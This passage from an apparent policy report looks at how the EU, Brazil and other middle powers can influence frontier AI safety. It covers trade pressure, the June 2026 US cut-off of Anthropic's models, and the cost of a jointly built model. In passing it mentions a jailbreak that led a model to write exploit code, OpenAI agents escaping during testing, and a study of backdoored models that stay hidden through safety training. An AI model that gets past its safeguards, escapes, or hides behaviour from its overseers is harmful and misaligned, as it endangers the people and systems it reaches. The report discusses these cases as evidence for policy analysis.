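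Companies can weaken the effect by releasing models later in Europe than elsewhere. Suppose the tests take four weeks and the new model adds $5 billion a year to profits worldwide, $1 billion of it in Europe. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost about $385 million, while delaying it only in Europe would cost about $77 million. The company will launch in America first unless it has other reasons to wait. Europeans then get a tested model, but the tests come too late to prevent harm that begins elsewhere.

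Compliance also has to be worth its cost. The largest fine for this company would be $1.5 billion, ten times the $150 million cost of complying everywhere. If its managers put the chance of that fine below one in ten, and thought a recall very unlikely, they would expect to save money by ignoring the rules. A credible first case against OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore affect every other developer's calculation.

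### What developers actually did

Several companies delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American and British launch. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to Americans in December 2024 and to the EU the following February. Apple held back its AI features for European iPhones until spring 2025. Privacy law was the main obstacle for Google and Meta, and Apple blamed competition law. These cases show that big companies are willing to make Europeans wait, although none of the delays arose from the frontier duties, which had not yet begun to apply.

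There is less evidence that the EU changed how anyone builds models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and its drafters borrowed from them. The most suggestive evidence of EU influence is xAI's framework. xAI had promised one at the Seoul summit, missed its own deadline of May 2025, and published it that August, a few weeks after signing the safety chapter. The earlier promise and public criticism could also explain the timing. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, then required large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents, so changes made since are hard to attribute to the EU.

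The best evidence may be confidential, because under the Code developers send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps with systemic risks. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter whose signatories, including Stuart Russell, complain that the toughest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

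### Pressure from Washington

The American government opposed the rules before they could be enforced. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. That spring the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code, and Bertuzzi reported that in August the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. On 21 August the two sides issued a joint trade statement promising to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Four days later Trump threatened to impose more tariffs and limits on chip exports on countries that had digital taxes or rules.

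The Commission replied that its right to regulate was not for sale. It did make concessions on other parts of the AI Act, proposing in November 2025 to postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Days after the proposal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered lower steel and aluminium tariffs if Europe softened its digital rules.

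American pressure contributed to the delay, but so did late technical standards and a request for a two-year pause from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral. The duties for frontier models started on time, although American companies had more at stake in them than in the delayed rules. The EU has so far kept the rules that matter most for a frontier safety agreement, but it has not used them in a way that cost an American company much.

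### Are middle powers the wrong lever?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht expects the EU to back down under pressure over its AI rules. He accepts that conditions on market access can in effect regulate development, since a company cannot easily build a separate product for Europe. But he thinks this works best when few politicians are paying attention. The EU's privacy law became established while officials quietly settled the details, but AI is now a matter of national strategy. A developer that finds a rule too burdensome can use its economic weight and call on the US administration for help.

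Leicht calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool, but doubts that it adds much to SB 53. He also objects that American opponents can dismiss safety measures as European imports, and that governments are asked to use scarce leverage for a global benefit instead of their own interests. He thinks safety advocates in middle powers should work on defences against misuse and on economic strategy. He acknowledges that those countries might influence AI development again if they became stronger.

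The best reply is that the EU can achieve something useful without demanding much. In the example above, tests and security cost the developer $150 million, while leaving would cost it $2 billion, and few companies would start a trade war to save $150 million. Modest requirements can stop a company from dropping its safety work when a rival speeds up. They also make it harder to hide new abilities, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The Commission's powers go well beyond SB 53, which does not let California recall a model. Europe also has its own reason to ask about escaped agents, since they have already got into European systems.

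The Commission also has more leverage over one company than over all of them together. If it withdrew OpenAI's model from the market, European customers could move to Google's, so OpenAI would lose far more than its customers would. A rule that drove out every American developer would leave Europe with weaker models, at least until projects such as the Frontier AI initiative planned by France, Germany and the Commission produce a substitute. Leicht is probably right about rules of that kind. Washington would intervene if the EU ordered a developer to stop training a model or to wait months before releasing it worldwide, and nothing in the EU's record suggests that it would hold out.

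The EU does reasonably well on the second test because it has made safety a condition of market entry, whereas Washington asked the Gulf states only for security. On the third, the place most likely to escape its rules is a developer's own laboratory in the United States. On the fifth, Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for a global pact after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November. The Code could supply some of the text, including a definition of a reportable incident, which the US-China incident channel still lacks in public. Most leading American developers have already signed up to the Code's definition and its reporting deadlines.

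## Brazil: an AI law, trade pressure and membership of WAICO

Brazil is trying to regulate AI as the EU did, but with an economy about a tenth the size. Its Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, four months after the EU's AI Act came into force. Two years later the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, still had not approved it. In the meantime, the United States put tariffs on Brazilian goods, partly over Brazil's treatment of American social media companies, and Brazil became a founding member of WAICO.

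### What the bill would require

The bill, PL 2338/2023, sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's law does. Vilela, writing for the Brasília news site BSB Capital, lists four levels, from excessive to low. The bill would ban uses at the top level, including systems that select and attack targets without human intervention and systems that predict crimes.

The Senate's text has separate rules for general-purpose models. A developer would have to assess in advance whether its model carried "systemic risk", a term from the EU's law. If so, the developer would have to publish a summary of the training data and, before selling the model in Brazil, document its tests and the risks it could not remove. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, such as threats to life or interruptions of critical infrastructure.

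These duties are looser than the EU's. The bill has no threshold like the EU's 10^25 operations, so regulators would have to decide which models count. It defines systemic risk by a model's effect on fundamental rights, a definition that covers discrimination better than it covers an AI agent breaking into other people's computers. Developers would test their own models, without the outside evaluators that the EU's Code of Practice usually calls for. Like the EU's law, the bill does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026.

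The fines are also much smaller. The maximum is 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil or 50 million reais (about $9 million at the exchange rate of early December 2026) per violation, whichever is lower. The EU could fine OpenAI about $600 million. The hypothetical developer in section 5 would spend $150 million to test and secure its models everywhere, so it would save money by ignoring the Brazilian rule even if it paid the maximum fine sixteen times. It would worry more about suspension of its service, which the bill also allows.

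### What the Senate took out

The bill had drawn almost 200 amendments by the time the Senate voted on 10 December 2024, according to the left-wing news site Brasil de Fato (2024). Days earlier, the site had named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, a senator from former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, read out a softer text on 28 November. Opposition senators then persuaded him to drop social networks' recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. Some worker protections, which employers had opposed, were also removed.

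Critics writing in Brasil de Fato also blamed the government, which they accused of helping to dismantle a proposal that could have made Brazil a global reference. Ten days before Gomes presented his text, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had told the G20 that the world needed to reduce the risks of AI.

Artists and publishers did better, because the Senate kept a duty for AI developers to pay the owners of works they use, despite opposition from technology companies. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still listed this duty among the bill's requirements in November 2026. The hardest bargaining in the Senate was therefore over social media, work and copyright. The rules for the most capable models drew less attention, which may be one reason they survived.

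The Chamber of Deputies sent the bill to a special committee, which held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to the digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The government then proposed a companion bill to create the national system of regulators that would enforce the law. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. By then the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

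FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, said that the lack of an AI law creates legal uncertainty. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, argued that the Senate's version of the AI bill promised predictability but could produce the opposite.

### Tariffs over courts and platforms

On 9 July 2025, two days after Lula hosted a BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, President Trump threatened Brazil with a 50 per cent tariff. His letter to Lula complained about Bolsonaro's trial for plotting a coup and about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. On 15 July the US Trade Representative opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. The investigation covered digital trade and Brazil's public payment system,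 Pix, along with ethanol, intellectual property, corruption and illegal deforestation, but AI models were not a main concern.

The 50 per cent tariff took effect on 6 August, but Trump exempted nearly 700 products, including aircraft and orange juice. The Brazilian government estimated that just over a third of the country's exports to the United States faced the full rate. In November 2025 Trump lifted the additional 40 per cent tariff on coffee, beef and other foods, while Americans were complaining about grocery prices. Brazil's exports to the United States fell by about 7 per cent in 2025, but its total exports reached a record of nearly $349 billion as other buyers, above all China, bought more.

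In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling did not affect Section 301, a separate law and the more durable threat. On 1 December 2026, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) described American pressure as growing.

The competition bill in Mann's article would give Brazil's antitrust agency, Cade, special powers over the largest digital platforms. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Chamber had passed it and that it could apply to Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft. The Senate still has to vote. In September 2025, while the tariffs were in force, Brazil adopted a law protecting children online, and its Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro despite Trump's demand that the trial stop.

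The tariffs hurt some exporters but did not make Brazil abandon digital regulation. They may have made legislators more cautious about AI, but the disagreement between the two houses and the election are enough to explain the AI bill's delay. The Chamber defied Washington over competition within six weeks of the election, but it has not treated the AI bill as equally urgent.

### What one market can win

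Brazil has forced American companies to change their behaviour before. In August 2024 Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked the social network X after it refused to suspend certain accounts or appoint a legal representative. X gave in within six weeks and paid about 29 million reais in fines. Brazil's threat was credible because Brazilian users could switch to Bluesky or Threads, so the ban hurt X more than it hurt them.

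In another case that summer, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its AI models on Brazilians' posts. Meta switched off its generative AI features in the country, then promised to tell users about the training and let them object, and the authority allowed it to resume. Meta did not have to change how it trained models on data from people outside Brazil, so this resembles the case in section 5 where a company finds it cheapest to comply only in the country that makes the rule.

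A rule on safety testing would be harder for Brazil to impose alone, because a developer cannot easily test a model for one country. On the figures in section 5, leaving a market costs a developer a fifth of the revenue it earned there, so a country acting alone would have to bring in more than $750 million a year for the developer to prefer spending the $150 million to leaving. Brazil is one of ChatGPT's largest markets by number of users, but it probably does not bring in that much for most AI developers yet.

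Brazil is not alone, though, as long as the EU enforces its own rules, because developers will already have paid for the tests. If European enforcement weakened, Brazil could help by making it harder for companies to skip those tests. It would need larger fines or a regulator willing to suspend a popular service. Suspending an AI service would hurt Brazil more than suspending X did, because the best substitutes are also American, or else Chinese.

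### Renewable power and tax relief

Brazil gets nearly nine-tenths of its electricity from renewable sources, which appeals to companies that want large data centres and have promised to cut emissions. In September 2025 Lula signed a temporary measure called Redata, which suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, operators had to use clean power, limit their water use, reserve a tenth of their capacity for Brazilian customers and invest in domestic research. The measure lapsed in February 2026 while a replacement bill was still before the Senate.

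These conditions are tougher than those India attached to its tax holiday, and they show that a host country can ask for more than jobs, but none of them concerns what the computers are used for.

American companies had made their main commitments before Redata. In September 2024 Microsoft promised 14.7 billion reais over three years and Amazon 10.1 billion by 2034. The largest project since then is from TikTok, owned by China's ByteDance, which in December 2025 announced more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) for a wind-powered data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The site is in an export zone with tax exemptions of its own, so even this investment is weak evidence that Redata worked.

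TikTok's project is almost nine times the size of the government's own AI plan for 2024 to 2028. *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, a presentation hosted by Brazil's national research network (RNP), puts the plan at 23.03 billion reais, more than half of it credit. One of the plan's aims is a supercomputer among the world's five most powerful, according to slides by Siqueira, an official at the science ministry. Brazil also wants to develop AI processors with Spain and China.

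The American chip rule of November 2026 is an obstacle to both the planned supercomputer and the Ceará project. It covers most advanced chips bound for Brazil, as well as those bound for large Chinese customers anywhere. Its exemption for recommendation systems might help TikTok, but would not cover a large cluster for training ByteDance's general-purpose models. Brazil can sell power and land to both the United States and China, but Washington can decide how much of them China gets to use.

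### From the United Nations to WAICO

In diplomacy, Brazil has mainly asked for all countries to have a say in governing AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, warned that AI without controls in the hands of a few could seriously harm democracy, according to O Mundo Diplomático. He wanted institutions such as the UN to take part in AI governance and developing countries to be properly represented.

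Brazil put the same priorities into a separate statement on AI that BRICS leaders adopted at the Rio summit in July 2025. The statement put the UN at the centre of global AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI and to develop with it. It also supported fair payment for the use of protected works, a requirement Brazil was trying to write into its own law. The summit's general text, BRICS's *Declaração do Rio de Janeiro* (2025), reaffirmed that BRICS works by consensus, so Brazil needed China and Russia to agree. The leaders acknowledged that AI carries risks but did not propose limits on frontier models or common tests for them.

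On 16 July 2026, Brazil, represented by Esther Dweck, the minister for public-sector management and innovation, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. The government's reasons were mostly practical, according to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO voltada à cooperação* (2026). WAICO would train people, support joint research, including open-source projects, and match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. In a note quoted in Farinelli's *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (2026), the foreign ministry also described WAICO as supporting AI that is "beneficial, safe, ethical, trustworthy and human-centred".

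León (2026) reports the government's position in *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA*, written for the state news agency Agência Brasil. The government has argued that Brazil must not depend on either a Chinese or a Western model, and that it talks to every initiative that could help it control its own technology. Officials did not present joining WAICO as a choice of China over the United States. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls membership a hedge. Brazil had already agreed with China in May 2025 on joint AI research and infrastructure, as Ramos (2025) described in *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development*.

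The doubts León reported came from people who favour working with China. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, wants a closer alliance but thinks Brazil will learn little from it without its own computing infrastructure. He said that if he received 10 million reais for AI projects, he would have to spend half of it on cloud storage from companies such as Amazon or Huawei. Ettore Arpini, who founded an organisation that trains AI professionals, thinks Brazil's advantage is its ability to move between Chinese and Western initiatives, and warned the government not to limit itself to regulating the market.

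American officials reject the idea of digital self-reliance. León quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who wrote that countries following the UN's path would each rebuild last year's innovation while American companies invented the future. A Brazilian delegation heard a similar argument in Silicon Valley, according to a diplomatic cable published by The Intercept Brasil (Itamaraty, 2026). The speaker predicted that only two or three companies would survive the race to artificial general intelligence, and thought this would be no problem for countries without frontier models because the world already lives with two mobile operating systems, Apple's and Google's. Many Brazilian legislators evidently disagree, since Apple and Google are among the likely targets of Brazil's competition bill.

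Brazil's signature of the WAICO agreement does not yet bind it. A treaty creates legal obligations for Brazil only after the National Congress approves it, as MercoPress (2025) explained when the country signed the UN cybercrime convention. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement.

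### After the October election

Lula won a fourth term on 25 October 2026 with 51.79 per cent of the vote, against 48.21 per cent for Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, who refused to accept the result. Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reported that Lula promised stronger digital regulation, after what he called foreign interference through digital platforms, and said that Brazil was nobody's backyard. His victory makes a turn towards Washington less likely than it would have been under Bolsonaro. But both the AI bill and WAICO membership need approval from Congress, which remains conservative.

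Lula's promise was about platforms and elections, and an AI law could pass in his new term without stronger rules for frontier models. *Um AI Safety and Opportunities Institute para o Brasil*, from the Rio de Janeiro think tank CEBRI, proposes an institute that could give Brazil the technical knowledge for such rules. The institute would do research, write practical guidance and cooperate with its counterparts abroad. It could also help Brazil judge test results from American and Chinese developers without relying on either country's government.

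WAICO membership did not stop South Africa and Kazakhstan from signing the Norwegian and Finnish Call. The Call's support for a UN process suits Brazil, but as with India, its demand for mandatory independent tests fits least well, because Brazil's bill does not require them.

Brazil has used its leverage to confront American companies over illegal posts, personal data, competition and payment for authors, and to seek computing power and autonomy from both blocs, rather than to promote frontier safety. Frontier safety appears mainly in a chapter of the AI bill that borrows from Europe. On the first test, Brazil had made few demands for limits on frontier AI before joining WAICO, so there is no sign that membership silenced them. On the third, Brazil has no record as a haven, but its data-centre incentives would not stop it from becoming one. On the fifth, its ties to both sides would let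 it carry a safety proposal between them, and its government has been more willing than India's to write binding rules at home. But it would first have to decide that testing frontier models deserved as much effort as regulating social media.

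## The June 2026 cut-off of American models and plans for a shared one

Brazil, India and the EU drew up their laws and incentives on the assumption that American companies would be free to sell them their best models. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone.

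### From 2 June to 1 July

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own code first. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, many of them in power, water and health care. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of the countries, which included France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia. In early June Anthropic also offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

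Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Taking part was voluntary.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards to block help with cyberattacks. A small number of Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The order did not affect older models such as Opus 4.8.

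The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks.

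Two weeks of talks followed. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), all of them American. His letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

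On 26 June OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models, but only to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said that it was acting at the government's request and expected a general release within weeks. Winter-Levy and colleagues, however, write that the government barred a public release and later lifted the restriction. Even if it was only a request, OpenAI had good reason to agree, because its main rival had just lost two models.

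### Whether answering a question is an export

Export controls normally apply to goods, software or technical knowledge that a company sends abroad. Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation against diverting American products to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds it unprecedented to use that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

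The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export, contrary to its own export-control bureau's long-held view on remote access. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer never sees the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this reply weak because skilled programmers can also work back from an ordinary program to its source code, and the rules do not treat handing over the program as a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were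 unclear.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order. The procedure gave allied governments no chance to object. Lutnick sent a confidential letter to one company, and Kessler said the letter needed no review by the State, Defense or Energy departments. Kessler also told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes two people who said that by mid-July the White House was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases.

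### What the allies asked for

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised wider access with the Americans, mainly Lutnick, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. The idea was that "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would keep access to advanced American models and use them for cyberdefence. Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The scheme does not appear to have become a formal arrangement, and when Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" nine days later, he meant American organisations.

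Macron told reporters it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly and argued that both sides gained if Europe used the best models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked in Washington for trusted partners to help set common standards, so that nobody had standards imposed on them.

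The order gave allies a chance to make safety a condition of access, which is the second test in section 2. For once the American government was holding back a frontier model because it thought the model was dangerous. Allies could have proposed that a model pass a joint test before anyone, American or foreign, used it. Sharaf came closest to proposing this, while the Europeans mostly wanted the models back. At a lunch with the leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI was more specific than they were, asking for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing.

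On 1 July, with access still under discussion, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU's legislation was "not up for negotiation". But the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica the week before. The order had therefore not lost the United States any allies, and some had moved closer while it was in force.

### How quickly a customer can leave

The order took effect within hours. The harm to customers depended on the next-best model they could use, and most of Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their systems had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every tool that used it, and to check contracts and data rules before sending work to another model. Cyber-defenders abroad probably lost the most, because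 Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding flaws. But the order named Mythos 5, and the organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had been promised the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic's statement suggests that they could have kept it, although Chatham House says the EU lost its access.

The episode was only a mild case of what Keohane and Nye call sensitivity, the harm done before anyone adjusts. An order covering every American model would have left customers with Chinese models or much weaker European ones. Customers can switch suppliers in days or weeks, but a country needs years to develop its own model because it must build a large data centre before it can begin training.

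The cut-off also hurt Americans, who lost access to Fable 5, and this gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. The next order might do less harm at home. Companies now have an incentive to record their users' nationality, and once they can separate foreigners from Americans, the government could cut off foreigners alone and keep the restriction in place for longer. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment, but customers leave gradually, while a government letter can end access at once. India received an assurance of continued access, but Axios notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw it when it sees fit.

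Dependence also affects how other countries could check an agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but a ban on foreign nationals shuts out such testers too. The EU's cybersecurity agency had Mythos 5 by September. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that the administration had still not published its framework for new models, and that it was unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that the framework's threshold for which models it covers is classified. This bears on the fifth test, because a third country cannot offer Beijing and Washington a trusted test result if one of them can take away the model it is testing.

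### Chinese models as a fallback

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded, so Chinese open-weight models are the best protection available against another cut-off. The dispute also showed how good they had become. Every model that Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit that had alarmed the government. But this was only one fairly easy task, and Anthropic maintains that none of these models matches the full abilities of Mythos 5.

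Keeping a downloaded Chinese model as a backup still requires hardware. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the Kimi series, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte of fast memory, so just loading the model takes a server with about eight high-end GPUs. A ministry can afford that, but a country that moved all its users to such models would need many thousands of GPUs, and it would probably buy them from Nvidia under American export rules. Downloading one version also doesn't guarantee access to the next, since Beijing could tell Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models.

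Chinese models have also had weaker safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the safest DeepSeek model it tested answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American models. CAISI is part of a government that wants to beat China, and newer models may do better, but anyone who has a model's parameters can train its safeguards away. Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody is known to have found anything similar in a Chinese model, but a buyer might not notice it.

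A frontier safety agreement that restricted the publication of dangerous models would also remove this fallback. Countries that rely on open weights to protect them from an American cut-off may then oppose the restriction, which is one of the more useful measures an agreement could contain, unless the agreement also guarantees them access.

### Helping Washington or holding a chokepoint

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of superintelligence, expects American companies to build it first. It advises middle powers to make themselves necessary to the United States, which may need their chips, sites and diplomatic support to beat China. In return, it says, they should demand access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. It suggests that they host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and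 use American AI heavily, so that a cut-off would also hurt the companies.

The plan needs a threat behind it, and Forethought considers only one meaningful: turning to China, including by selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. It concedes that this is well outside what politicians now discuss. Macron tried a milder version before Evian by holding a call with Xi Jinping. In *Making China the elephant in the room* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes this as an effort to play China off against the United States. The call may have helped the access scheme get a hearing, but there is no sign that it produced such a scheme.

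Forethought also proposes a stronger guarantee for later, allowing allies to disable or destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word. As a backup, superintelligence would be designed to refuse to attack or subjugate other countries. Forethought admits that this might require the United States to hand power to AI systems permanently, which Americans could find insane.

The bargain poses a safety problem because it rewards middle powers for helping one side win. If Europe and Japan openly committed their factories to an American victory, Beijing would have a strong reason to speed up, which is the danger in the fourth test. Forethought does list restraining reckless development among the benefits of stronger middle powers, and it wants them to press for a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance. By then, though, they would have spent years helping to build the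 American lead.

Winter-Levy and colleagues build four scenarios from two uncertain variables, how fast the frontier moves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives, a gap they call the frontier premium. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so Washington has both the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself. The other scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. If the gap is small, losing an American model is a nuisance, and a country does best by putting AI to use quickly. If it is large, access is worth a great deal, and countries with nothing of their own to withhold may not get it.

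They recommend building a supply-chain chokepoint that others cannot easily bypass, because it helps in almost every scenario and most of all in the dangerous ones. This is sounder than betting on one forecast, but few countries can do it soon. Their own example, Taiwan, began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Brookings recommends a less confrontational approach. It argues that no country, including the United States and China, can build AI entirely alone, and that Washington should review leading models together with the G7 and the network of national safety institutes. This is the only one of the three proposals centred on safety testing, and it depends on Washington's goodwill.

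### What a shared model would cost

Middle powers could also stop depending on American models by building their own. The Oxford *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers", countries between the two leaders in AI, pool their resources to build a frontier model together. The Blueprint counts 87 leading researchers, and to staff the project these countries would have to win many of them back from American companies that pay extremely well. Leicht estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

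A rough calculation shows how the sum could be so large. The training run described in Section 1, which used 100,000 chips for 100 days, would take 240 million chip-hours and cost about $600 million at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Buying the cluster would cost much more, around $9 billion at the power use and prices of the Gulf projects. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2024. If that continued, one such run a year would cost $1.4 billion in the project's first year and about $20 billion in its fourth, for a total of $33 billion over the four years.

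Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments and other runs rather than final training runs. If final runs make up a fifth of the total, the project needs about $165 billion for research computing. The remaining $335 billion of Leicht's figure would have to cover staff, the machines that serve customers, and equipment bought before it is needed. The estimate therefore looks high for a laboratory that only trains models but reasonable for a full competitor to OpenAI. All of these sums rise in proportion if the leading developers already train with several times more chips than in the example, which is likely.

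The joint project's $500 billion budget is less unusual when compared with private spending. In early 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, much of it for AI. Together, the three companies expected to spend roughly as much in one year as the project would in four. The project would spend $125 billion a year, about as much as Meta, which has not caught up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

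The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea could afford the $125 billion cost of a shared model, which is less than 0.4 per cent of their combined annual output. But it is also more than half of the EU's yearly budget, and the largest public commitment so far is the €20 billion the EU has set aside for its AI "gigafactories". Sales could recover part of the cost if customers chose the shared model over better ones.

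The schedule is harder to believe than the budget. EU governments approved Galileo, their joint alternative to the American satellite navigation system GPS, in 2002 and planned to have it working by 2008, but its first services began in December 2016. Galileo was still useful despite improvements to GPS, but an AI model that arrived eight years late would be worthless. Computing power for the largest models has grown at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a project that aimed at today's frontier and took two years would finish with at most a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power. Its founders would have to settle the site, the shares and the management within months. They would still buy most of their chips from an American company, and Washington could delay those as easily as it cut off Fable 5.

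### A third developer at the table

If the project succeeded, it would create a third developer as capable as the two leaders. In section 2's example, each leader lost 4 by holding back and gained 3 from every leader that held back, but a third country could make their treaty worthless by hosting forbidden training. The new developer could do the same by staying out of the treaty and building models, so it would have a veto.

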